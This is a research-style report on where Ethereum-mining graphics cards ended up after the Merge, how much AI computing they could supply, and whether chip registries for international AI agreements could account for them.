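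TechPowerUp reports that customs officers intercepted 5,840 graphics cards from the Chinese division of XFX, a card brand, on the border between Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Stickers hid the cards' real models and apparently showed cheaper ones. Officers found at least three mislabelled cards in their first inspection and later found that the whole shipment was mislabelled. TechPowerUp doesn't describe the cards as used or link them to mining, but the case suggests how unreliable a customs declaration can be when nobody has checked it against the cards.

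The evidence from South and Southeast Asia is anecdotal. Neither the June 2022 post about "South Asian ecafes" nor the report of miners in Vietnam washing their cards shows that any card left its country. BIS's concern about Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand relates to advanced chips, so it isn't evidence that old gaming cards went there.

There seems to be no reliable count for Russia or Kazakhstan either. Many miners moved to Kazakhstan after China banned mining in 2021, but the best-known figures cover Bitcoin ASICs, not graphics cards. Russia's shortage of official supply and its legalisation of parallel imports make a trade in used cards plausible, but they don't show how large that trade was, or even whether more used cards entered Russia than left it.

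### What investigators have traced

Recent criminal cases give a better idea of what a determined government can find out, though they involve newer and much more expensive chips. In August 2025, the US Justice Department charged two people in California with sending advanced Nvidia chips to China without licences. According to the complaint, their company made at least 20 shipments to freight firms in Southeast Asia, but the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. Investigators also found messages about the shipments on the defendants' phones. These were allegations, but they suggest that payment records can reveal a buyer who doesn't appear in the shipping documents.

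In another case, which the department made public that December, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty and admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of data-centre chips. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in payments back to China. The authorities also seized chips before they left the country. Investigators who have the chips can also trace them by serial number.

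Goods are harder to investigate once they are abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of the US Congress are seeking records of an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia chips and asking whether American officials mishandled it. That dispute concerns advanced chips, on which governments have a strong reason to spend time and money.

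Exporting an ex-mining RTX 3080 is usually legal, and without a suspected crime, investigators would struggle to justify searching phones or demanding bank records. A lawful shipment may therefore leave less public evidence than a smuggled one. American exporters must generally keep their own records for five years, so for cards shipped in October 2022, that obligation ends in October 2027.

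## How well can anyone work out where the cards are now?

Anyone looking for the cards in late 2026 can follow the records forward from the first sale, or look for cards in use today and try to work out which ones once mined Ethereum. The second method avoids the gaps in the records, but a card in use leaves few public traces, and almost none of them distinguish a former mining card from an identical one used only for games.

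### Signs that a card is still in use

This table compares six places to look for the cards, including the monthly hardware survey on Steam, a large online store for PC games. The rows on rental sites, repair shops and driver data describe common practice.

| Source | Existence | Owner | Location | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold listings | Yes, on the day of sale | Only the marketplace knows | Only the marketplace knows | Counts sales, not cards; misses cards nobody resells |
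| Mining hashrate | Yes, roughly | No | No | Includes ASICs and newer cards; misses idle cards |
| Steam's hardware survey | Yes, by model | No | A hint, from users' languages | Covers only gaming computers; the sample shifts from month to month |
| GPU rental sites | Yes, while online | The host's account | Usually a country | Favours cards with plenty of memory; one card may be on several sites |
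| Repair shops | Yes, though broken | The customer's name | The shop's area | Covers only cards worth repairing |
| Drivers' usage data | Yes, while online | An account at most | Approximate, from the internet address | Misses offline machines and many servers |

Sold listings are a poor guide to how many cards are left. A card sold in 2022, 2024 and 2026 counts three times, while one that a gamer bought in November 2022 and still uses counts once, in a listing the public can no longer see.

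Hashrate is the only measure that ever covered most of the cards, and it was worked out from the difficulty of blocks rather than by counting machines. A block's difficulty is the average number of guesses miners need to find it. Kiffer and colleagues added up the difficulty of all the blocks found in the previous hour and divided by 3,600 to get guesses per second. The result is the same whether the guesses came from one warehouse or ten thousand bedrooms, so it can't be used to locate the cards. Their measurements stop on 1 March 2023, and repeating the calculation today would count the remaining cards together with ASICs and with gaming cards that went on sale after the Merge.

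Kiffer and colleagues also mention miners who rented out their GPUs on decentralised marketplaces. A rental site could reveal more about a card than hashrate does, because customers want to know what they are renting and roughly where it is. The site's software runs on the host's computer and could read the card's UUID, but the site would have no sales record to match it with. Hosts can disguise their location, and an old card with 8 GB of memory may not earn enough to be worth listing.

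A repair shop may have the best record of any single card, because it handles the card itself and records the customer's name. But each shop sees very few cards, and shops don't normally pool their records.

Nvidia may have the most data on where the cards are, because software that comes with a card can report the model over the internet, and the connection's IP address gives an approximate location. But the address doesn't identify the card's owner, and Nvidia doesn't appear to publish a count of old cards by country, so outsiders can't use this data.

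### What the Steam survey can count

Each month Valve, which runs Steam, asks a random selection of users for permission to record what hardware they have. Valve describes the survey as optional and anonymous and doesn't attach the answers to users' accounts, so even Valve couldn't use the published results to find a card's owner.

Steam's hardware survey should pick up ex-mining cards once gamers buy them, because mining farms don't run Steam and gamers' computers probably do. The RTX 3070 seems to fit this pattern. Its share of Steam users rose from 2.13% in May 2022, before the Merge (80 Level, *Number of Steam Users With RTX 3070 and 3080 Keeps Growing*), to 4.27% by February 2025 (HotHardware, *Steam's New Hardware Survey Shows Big Changes To GPU, RAM And OS*, 2025). If Steam had 150 million users, the increase would be about 3.2 million computers.

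Not all of that can be credited to miners, because shops kept selling new RTX 3070s after May 2022. The survey results also changed sharply in February 2025, when the share of computers set to Simplified Chinese rose by 21 percentage points to just over half and the share with 32 GB of main memory rose by 14 points. Gamers can't have replaced that much hardware in four weeks, so the survey must have reached a different mix of people. HotHardware suggested that Chinese internet cafés had become busier, or that the survey had a bug.

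Something similar happened in September 2026 to the RTX 5070, which went on sale in 2025 and so can't have mined Ethereum. Schroth's *September Steam Survey* (2026) reports that its share rose 2.30 points in a month to 5.86%, and attributes most of the rise to an increase in Chinese respondents. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports a share of 3.68% in November, up 0.12 points from October. The October share must therefore have been 3.56%, the same as in August.

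*GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal* (Lilly, 2026) cites an estimate of 150 million to more than 200 million monthly Steam users. Even at 150 million, a swing of 2.30 percentage points represents about 3.5 million computers that seemed to gain an RTX 5070 in September and lose it in October. That is more than two fifths of 8.1 million, the lower estimate of the number of cards that stopped mining, so noise in the survey could easily hide a real movement of ex-mining cards.

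The survey is better evidence that cards from the mining era survive in large numbers. In July 2026 the RTX 3060 was still the most common model, at about 3.71% of users, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026). Assuming one computer per user, that would be 5.6 million computers out of 150 million, or 7.4 million out of 200 million. But Nvidia sold the RTX 3060 with a limiter on Ethereum mining, so many of these cards were probably never used for mining. TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* (2026) also reports a rumour that several brands would resume selling new RTX 3060s in the summer of 2026. If they did, the survey doesn't distinguish those cards from the old ones.

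### How quickly a trail runs out

Following the records forward from the first sale avoids this problem, but each resale is another chance to lose the card. Suppose a share *r* of all transfers leaves a usable record. If transfers are independent of one another, the chance of following a card through *k* of them is:

Chance of an unbroken trail = *r*^*k*

| Share of transfers recorded | 1 transfer | 2 transfers | 3 transfers | 5 transfers |
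|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 22% | 8% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.2% |

Ex-mining cards are often sold three times. A miner sells the card to a dealer, the dealer sells it to a gamer, and the gamer sells it a few years later to pay for an upgrade. If an investigator has a 60% chance of tracing each sale, they would reach the current owner of about 22 in every 100 such cards.

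All of these shares are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured the real share. A usable record must identify both the card and its next owner, still exist, and be available to the investigator. Most eBay sales leave no usable record, because the listing has no serial number. For cards sold one at a time, 60% is therefore probably too high.

The assumption that transfers are independent is also doubtful. A company that keeps good invoices tends to deal with other companies that do, while someone who buys a card for cash may well sell it for cash. Suppose half of all cards pass only between careful traders, who record 90% of transfers, and half pass between careless ones, who record 30%. The average is still 60%, but after three transfers the investigator can follow 38% of the cards instead of 22%.

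This is less encouraging than it looks, because 96% of the cards the investigator can follow come from the careful half, so they are not a fair sample. If most of them turned out to be in offices in Germany, that would be poor evidence of where the cards sold for cash are.

One event can also break many trails at once, such as a dealer going bankrupt and losing its log or a platform deleting a year of sales. If a refurbisher relabels a card, even perfect records kept by later owners may not connect the new number to the old one. Because companies delete old records, a card can become harder to trace each year even if its owner keeps it.

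### How many of the cards are left?

A starting number and a yearly loss rate are enough for a rough estimate of how many cards survive. Between 8.1 million and 17.5 million cards had stopped mining by March 2023. If 10% of the remaining cards are lost each year, 66% are left after four years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 5.3 million to 11.5 million cards.

| Yearly losses | Left from 8.1 million | Left from 17.5 million |
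|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6 million | 14.3 million |
| 10% | 5.3 million | 11.5 million |
| 20% | 3.3 million | 7.2 million |

These totals leave out the machines that were still mining in March 2023. At the same two average speeds, those machines would add 1.1 million to 2.4 million cards before losses, or fewer if many of them were ASICs.

The 10% failure rate is an assumption, and there seems to be no good figure to replace it, because nobody appears to have published a study that followed a large group of ex-mining cards until they broke. Mining kept the fans and memory working day and night, and heat ages both. On the other hand, a card that runs at a steady temperature avoids the repeated expansion and contraction that can crack solder joints, and many miners lowered their cards' power limits to save electricity.

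Repair shops can't answer the question because they rarely know how many cards of the same kind are still working. For example, the German service with the 48 defective cards saw only cards that people had sent in, and probably none of those had ever been used for mining.

A bulk dealer could do better if it had bought 10,000 cards from mining farms, logged their serial numbers and sold them with a one-year warranty, because its returns would give a minimum failure rate for that year. Separating the effect of mining from ordinary ageing would also require a comparison with gaming cards of the same model and age.

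Some cards fail, and people also throw away working ones that are too slow to be worth selling, which makes the top of the range less likely. The estimate of 17.5 million assumes that many of the cards were old and slow, and owners had most reason to scrap those. If that larger, slower stock shrank by 20% a year and the 8.1 million fast cards by 10%, the survivors would number 7.2 million and 5.3 million. For 14 million to have survived, the stock must have included a great many old cards, and owners must have thrown out very few of them.

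### Why data-centre chips are easier to find

Outsiders know much more about the chips in AI data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

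The paper calls these units chips, but Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million is in H100-equivalents sold through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. For example, Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a Google chip that does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The 78% is therefore a share of computing power, and the share of physical chips could be different.

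Researchers can trace much of the world's AI computing power because a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Researchers can divide chip makers' sales among buyers using the buyers' financial reports, analysts' estimates and news of large orders. They don't follow individual chips, so even an accurate estimate of Google's share wouldn't show where its chips are.

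The ownership estimates also don't show which country the chips are in. Epoch AI tracks location in a separate survey of large data centres, whose coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. Coverage had reached 26% by the end of March 2026, and *AI data centers* reports 44% across 86 sites in September. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is 46% on 3 December 2026. It is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

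Epoch AI finds large AI data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Their rows of cooling units, backup generators and, usually, electrical substations are all visible from above. The researchers can count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat a building gives off, and from that how much power its computers use. They then divide by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the equipment, to get an approximate number of chips. The survey misses some smaller sites, and Epoch AI warns that those under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

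Much smaller sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect a data centre of about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide it. In a test, one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

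Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis, but their reasoning also applies to those cards. An RTX 3080 is rated at 320 watts, so 10 MW would run about 31,000 of them, ignoring cooling and the rest of each computer. A building would need to hold about that many before it stood out in a satellite image. A room with 1,000 cards uses about a third of a megawatt, which is unremarkable for a business. Electricity records might reveal a larger site but not its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, whose steady power use resembles that of an AI data centre.

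Sales figures can't show where the gaming cards are now either. Nvidia's accounts cover only the first sale, and most current owners don't publish accounts. Some do, including the mining companies Hut 8 and HIVE, but as far as anyone knows, no five owners hold anything close to 71% of the ex-mining cards.

Expensive chips can go missing too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Researchers could spot the gap because it was so large. A hundred thousand used RTX 3080s, at the average eBay price in May 2023, would have been worth about $46 million, or 1.4% of the gap. Ordinary differences in how two countries record their trade could completely hide an amount that small.

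### The total and the single card

Researchers can estimate the number of surviving cards without finding any of them, using Ethereum's hashrate before the Merge, an average speed per card and a loss rate. A better figure for any of the three would improve the estimate. For now, several million is a reasonable estimate, and 5 million to 7 million is more plausible than 14 million.

A particular card is harder to locate. Suppose that the 200 RTX 3080s the miner in Ohio sold in October 2022 have each been transferred three times since, that 60% of transfers were recorded, and that 10% of the remaining cards stopped working each year. About 131 would still work. The investigator could trace about 43 of the 200 to their latest owner, including some that no longer work, but would have to try all 200 to find out which 43. Any of the other 157 could be in a gaming PC in Ohio, a server in China or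 a landfill.

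## How much AI computing could these cards supply?

Nobody knows where most of the surviving cards are, but we can estimate their combined computing power from their number and specifications. If 5.3 million cards of the RTX 3080's class still work, they amount to about 320,000 H100-equivalents for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Epoch AI's standard measure, which counts 8-bit arithmetic, gives about twice that number. Both totals are small compared with the computing power of the world's AI data centres. The usable amount is smaller still, because the cards have little memory and slow connections and use a lot of electricity.

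### Converting cards into H100s

AI programs spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. To get each entry in the result, a chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. In training, developers commonly store the numbers in 16 bits but keep the total in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't build up.

For this kind of arithmetic, Nvidia's technical paper on the RTX 3080 gives a top speed of 59.5 trillion operations per second. On its H100 product page, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion, but that includes the shortcut of skipping zeros. An early data sheet, Nvidia (2024), explains that the speed halves without the shortcut, which leaves about 990 trillion. The conversion is then:

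59.5 ÷ 990 ≈ 0.06 of an H100 per card

5.3 million cards × 0.06 ≈ 320,000 H100-equivalents

Comparing this total with a world total requires measuring both in the same unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold for AI, defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit operations per second. An RTX 3080 can do 238 trillion and an H100 1,979 trillion, so each RTX 3080 counts as 12% of an H100 and the total rises to about 640,000 H100-equivalents.

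The choice of unit matters little for most AI chips, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. The RTX 3080 is an exception because it runs 16-bit arithmetic at half speed when it keeps the running total in 32 bits. The RTX A6000, a workstation card with the same GPU design, doesn't slow down, so Nvidia seems to use the limit to separate its gaming cards from its professional ones.

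The surviving cards would equal 3.2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's measure, or 1.6% by the stricter 16-bit measure. They would add to that total, since Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world total tripled in 2025 and was likely to grow two- to threefold again in 2026. It would then reach 40 million to 60 million by the end of 2026, and the cards would equal between 0.5% and 1.6% of it, depending on the growth and the measure used.

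### Why the real figure is lower

The estimate of 320,000 assumes that every surviving card is as good as an RTX 3080, is in a working computer and does AI calculations continuously at top speed. It is a practical ceiling, but not a strict one. A stock entirely of RTX 3070s would come to about 345,000, because that model does slightly more arithmetic relative to its mining speed. The machines still mining in March 2023 could add about 40,000 more.

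Many of the real cards were much less suited to AI because they lacked Tensor Cores, Nvidia's units for multiplying matrices. Nvidia brought these to gaming cards in 2018, so its older gaming cards don't have them. AMD's mining-era gaming cards have no equivalent. Of the twelve popular mining cards that Kiffer and colleagues used for their speed comparisons, only four have Tensor Cores.

A larger number of older cards can therefore supply less AI computing. In the earlier example of about 19 million cards, RTX 3080s and much slower old cards each supplied half of the hashrate. If the old cards were RX 580s, each did about 6 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a tenth as many as an RTX 3080. Before any losses, that mix would supply roughly 370,000 H100-equivalents. Reaching the same hashrate with only RTX 3080s would take 9.2 million cards, which would supply about 550,000. Uncertainty about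 the number of old cards therefore affects the estimate of AI computing less than it affects the card count.

Most of the surviving cards are also either in use for something other than AI or idle. A gamer's card may run games for two hours a day and sit idle for the other 22. If owners made one card in ten available for AI, the 16-bit total would be 32,000 H100-equivalents.

### Memory

This table compares three mining-era cards with an H100, using Nvidia's specifications. The speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic with a 32-bit total.

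| | RTX 3070 | RTX 3080 | RTX 3090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second | 40.6 | 59.5 | 71 | 990 |
| Share of an H100 | 4.1% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 100% |
| Memory | 8 GB | 10 GB | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed (GB per second) | 448 | 760 | 936 | 3,350 |
| Power | 220 W | 320 W | 350 W | 700 W |

An AI model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers set during training, and these need to fit in the card's memory for the model to run fast. At 16 bits each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB, too much for an RTX 3080. Rounding them to 4 bits shrinks the model to 4 GB, which fits easily, but some quality is lost. A model with 120 billion parameters needs about 60 GB even at 4 bits, so it would take at least seven RTX 3080s once working space is included.

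Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the computer must also store each parameter's latest adjustment and running averages of past adjustments. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so 10 GB would hold a model of roughly 600 million parameters, not counting intermediate results.

An RTX 3080 has 6% of an H100's arithmetic speed but 23% of its memory speed. Memory speed limits how fast a language model can generate text for one person, as it limited Ethereum mining. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read essentially all of an ordinary model's parameters. An RTX 3080 can read 760 GB a second, so with a 4 GB model it could produce at most 190 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone reads.

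An H100's advantage over an RTX 3080 grows when it serves many people at once, because it can read the parameters once and use them to answer dozens of requests. An RTX 3080 can also combine requests, but it has less memory to hold them and less spare arithmetic speed.

### Links between cards

When several cards work on one model, they have to exchange results constantly. H100s in the same server do this over Nvidia's NVLink connection at 900 GB a second. The RTX 3070 and RTX 3080 can't use NVLink, so they communicate through the motherboard at 64 GB a second at best.

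Mining machines were usually slower still. Mining involves very little data, so many miners attached each card to the motherboard with a cheap adapter that had a single data lane, which carries about 2 GB a second. They also tended to buy weak processors and little main memory. To train AI models on such a machine, an owner would have to rebuild most of it around the cards.

Cards in different houses can exchange data only over the internet. One full set of 16-bit adjustments for a model with a billion parameters is 2 GB, which takes 160 seconds to upload at 100 megabits per second. Ordinary training requires an exchange at every step, and there may be hundreds of thousands of steps.

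### Electricity

It takes about 17 RTX 3080s to match one H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Together they draw 5.3 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $12.80 a day for the 3080s and $1.70 for the H100. The gap is half as large for 8-bit arithmetic.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, which is at least 670 watts per H100-equivalent. RTX 3080s need about 2,700 watts per H100-equivalent by the same 8-bit measure. Running all 5.3 million would take 1.7 gigawatts for the cards alone. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, including cooling and other equipment, and supplied 2.7 times as much computing as the cards would.

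Free hardware doesn't always make up for this. At 190 tokens a second, an RTX 3080 running the small model described above uses about five cents of electricity per million tokens. Nvidia cites an estimate of nine cents per million tokens for an H100 running GPT-OSS-120B, a model with 15 times as many parameters, and two cents for its newer B200. GPT-OSS-120B's cost is lower because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and the RTX 3080 would cost less per token if it answered several requests at once. Even so, a business selling AI services would struggle to compete using RTX 3080s, though a hobbyist who already owns one may not care.

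### Which jobs suit the cards?

The cards work best on jobs that fit on one card and don't need a fast connection to others.

| Job | Suitability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running a small language model for one person | Good | Fits in memory at 4 bits |
| Transcribing recordings or making images | Good with a small enough model | Each file or image is a separate job |
| Rendering animation | Good | Each card can work on its own frame |
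| Fine-tuning a small model | Possible | Needs methods that save memory |
| Running a model with 120 billion parameters | Poor | Takes at least seven cards |
| Training a leading model from scratch | Very poor | Too little memory and slow links |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for example on a company's own documents. An owner can do this on a 10 GB card by rounding the model's parameters to 4 bits, leaving them fixed, and training only a small set of additional ones. Animators use the same cards for rendering, so they compete with AI users for them.

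### What did miners do with their cards?

Hut 8 and HIVE, the two large miners that moved their GPUs to AI and other heavy computing, also expanded their ASIC mining. Kiffer and colleagues note that both reported major losses. These losses are weak evidence about the firms' AI business, because both also mined Bitcoin, whose price fell by more than half in 2022. One report they cite, on a growing loss at Hut 8, came out in November 2022, when any AI business on the old cards would have been only about two months old.

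Later AI revenue at such companies isn't good evidence of how much AI computing the old cards could supply either. Both firms went on to buy new data-centre GPUs for AI customers, so their AI sales came partly from chips that had never mined Ethereum. Some mining cards were also better suited to AI work than others. The researchers' list of popular models includes the RTX A5000, a workstation card with 24 GB of memory, which would be far more useful to a business customer than an 8 GB gaming card.

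Smaller miners could rent out their cards on decentralised marketplaces. The owner installs the marketplace's software and sets a price, and customers pay by the hour to run their programs on the owner's machine. The rent has to cover electricity, which is about three cents an hour for an RTX 3080 at full power, as well as the rest of the computer and the marketplace's fee. Unlike a miner, the owner needs customers and earns nothing when nobody is renting the card.

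A customer can rent a single card for an afternoon to make images, or a few cards in one machine for fine-tuning. Renting a thousand cards in a thousand homes is possible in principle, but those cards could exchange data only over the internet.

### Used prices in 2026

Used prices give some evidence of demand for old cards. The RTX 3090 sold for an average of $834 on eBay in September 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. TweakTown's *Modders are selling RTX 2080 Ti GPUs with 22GB VRAM on eBay* reports that one sold for around $1,200 in 2026, when the model was about six years old. That is 44% more, although graphics cards normally lose value every year.

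Part of the rise in used card prices reflects a general memory shortage. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, says new cards are expensive partly because video memory costs more, and Peachey (2026), in *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think*, also links the value of old cards to the shortage. Murtaza (2026), in *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay*, reports that average increase over just six weeks. The RTX 5080 and RX 7900 XTX rose 27%, but both went on sale after the Merge.

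New card prices rose faster. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% increase in three months, based on the cheapest card of each model in stock in ten countries. In the United States, the RTX 5050, an entry-level card, went from $310 to $420 in one month. A gamer who can't afford a new card may buy a used one or keep the old one for longer, and neither adds to the supply of AI computing.

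Comparing old cards with different amounts of memory shows AI's effect on prices more clearly. The RTX 2080 Ti has 11 GB and averaged $464 in September 2022. By 2026 an unmodified one cost $300 to $400, while the RTX 3090 had gained value. The Titan RTX uses the same GPU design as the 2080 Ti but has 24 GB, and it cost about $800. Games rarely need 24 GB, but a language model that doesn't fit in memory runs very slowly, so demand from AI users probably explains much of the price difference.

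Buyers pay for more than memory, though. A converted RTX 3080 with 20 GB cost only about $445 in August 2026, perhaps because buyers trust a workshop's soldering less than a factory's. TweakTown found at least 38 buyers who reported that their converted 2080 Tis worked as advertised, but that is a tiny sample.

These prices suggest that AI demand is strongest for a minority of the former mining cards. Tom's Hardware recorded 1,121 sales of the RTX 3090 in September 2022, compared with 4,987 for the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 combined. Those three cards usually have 8 to 10 GB of memory.

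### Do the cards matter beside data centres?

The cards could reasonably be ignored. A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and the total grows each year by several times the cards' combined power. Colossus 1, a single data centre in Memphis that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. By the same 8-bit measure, all the surviving cards together would have about twice as much computing power, but nobody could use them all. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

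The surviving cards aren't a large part of the world's gaming hardware. Manufacturers shipped more than 12 million graphics cards a quarter in 2021, over twice the 5.3 million surviving cards, and newer cards are faster. Someone who wanted untracked computing power could buy a recent gaming card in a shop.

On the other hand, a fixed amount of computing power becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. If "dozens" means 24, each run takes about 42,000 H100-equivalents, or between 350,000 and 700,000 RTX 3080s. If better algorithms halved the computing needed each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the same result would take 44,000 to 88,000 cards after three years, or at most 2% of the surviving cards. Over those three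 years, the stock of cards, losing 10% a year, would have shrunk by only 27%.

This calculation leaves out the slow links between machines, which researchers are also working on. One approach lets each machine train on its own for many steps before it exchanges results with the others, and compresses what it sends. If the machines communicate once every hundred steps and send an eighth as much data each time, they send only 1/800 as much overall. Training this way can make the model learn less from each step, and each machine still needs enough memory to hold its share of the model.

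The two sides are partly answering different questions. Better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed to reach a fixed level of capability, such as enough to help with a cyberattack, so the old cards matter to someone worried about that. Better algorithms don't make the cards any more important in a race to build the best model, because data centre owners benefit from them too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, but its list of things inspectors would have to rule out includes large, decentralised collections of AI chips. Matching just 1,000 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic would take nearly 17,000 RTX 3080s. Together the cards would draw 5.3 megawatts, over seven times as much as the H100s, so the organiser of a secret project would have good reason to prefer a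 small number of new chips. Spreading the cards across thousands of homes would hide the power use, but the organiser would then need thousands of cooperative or unwitting hosts.

Running models is a more realistic use of these cards than training them. A developer can train a small model in a data centre and publish it, and anyone with a suitable card can then download it and run it on that card alone. If owners used 1% of the surviving cards this way, they could run 53,000 copies at once. As developers make models of the same size more capable, the same cards become more useful.

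## What could a chip registry do about cards already sold?

A chip registry would list current owners and locations, so the owner of an ex-mining card could register it despite the gaps in its history. Registration could take just an identifier, a name and an address. The difficulty is getting millions of owners to register, and most designs avoid this problem by covering only chips made for data centres.

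### How a registry would work

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes an international registry for cutting-edge AI chips. The manufacturer would give each chip a physical identifier during production. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, which officials could audit to find missing chips and decide who was liable for them.

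*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) places the main duty on data centre operators. An operator would register its chips and their location with a central regulator, and the registry would record the new owner and location at each transfer. Inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the listed chips was there. Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be ready in less than a year.

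A chip registry would work much like car registration. Suppose a company in Texas registers 1,000 new chips and sells 100 of them to a firm in Nevada. Once the companies report the sale, the registry shows 900 chips in Texas and 100 in Nevada. If one of the 100 turns up in a country where it shouldn't be, the Nevada firm has to explain how it got there. If nobody reported the sale, the Texas company would have to explain, which gives it a good reason to report.

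The identifier needs to be hard to remove or copy, since refurbishers can change labels and circuit boards. Sastry and colleagues say that how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny, random manufacturing differences into a fingerprint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that this technique needs more research, but rates registries in general as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

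A chip could also help confirm its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that running such a system, with several dozen servers worldwide, would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could hold the key. Nvidia's mining-era gaming cards have nothing comparable, so a software update couldn't give them a trustworthy location check.

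### New chips and old ones

A registry started now could cover new chips from the moment they are made. According to Scher and Thiergart, cutting-edge AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, while millions of older ones are already in use and have never been centrally recorded. Barnett (2026) finds in *The Closing Window* that new production is "considerably easier" to track than chips already sold.

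Koopmanschap and Barten treat new and existing chips as separate problems. They expect tracking of new chips to keep working even if small amounts of computing power become dangerous, because each chip is registered from the start. Finding existing chips becomes much harder as the dangerous amount shrinks. But if every new chip enters the registry, governments need to search for the old ones only once.

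If the world's AI computing power kept growing two- to threefold a year and the registry covered every new data-centre chip, older unregistered chips would provide only 11% to 25% of the total after two years. A census could then find many of them. In *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in safeguards, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose basing a census on manufacturers' records. They expect good coverage because a few large companies hold most of the chips and export rules already require them to keep records.

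A census of ex-mining cards would work poorly by comparison. Manufacturers' records can identify only the first buyers at best, and the miner in Ohio could only reply that he had sold all 200 of his cards. Owners would also lack the Texas company's incentive to report a sale, because an old card has no registered owner who remains liable for it. The present owner could therefore stay silent at little risk.

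Registry proposals therefore tend to leave out gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations, but they leave consumer GPUs to further research. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which tested ways of recognising AI training on several kinds of GPU, notes that proposed rules generally don't cover consumer hardware.

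### Should consumer GPUs be exempt?

Aarne and Petrie make the fullest case for exempting gaming cards. They argue that governments couldn't practically recall the cards people already own. While those cards remain available, they say, restrictions on new ones would do little to stop a malicious buyer, but everyone else would still bear the administrative burden and have less access to computing power. They hold this view even though they write that Nvidia's leading gaming GPUs aren't dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre GPUs, and are arguably better value.

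They also doubt that anyone could secretly build a large stockpile of gaming cards. The earlier figures support this view. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. Matching 10,000 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic would take about 166,000 RTX 3080s, or 3% of the surviving cards if there are 5.3 million of that class. That is nearly nine times as many cards as eBay sellers sold across all tracked models in November 2022, the busiest month after the Merge. Dealers would probably notice such a buyer, and prices would rise.

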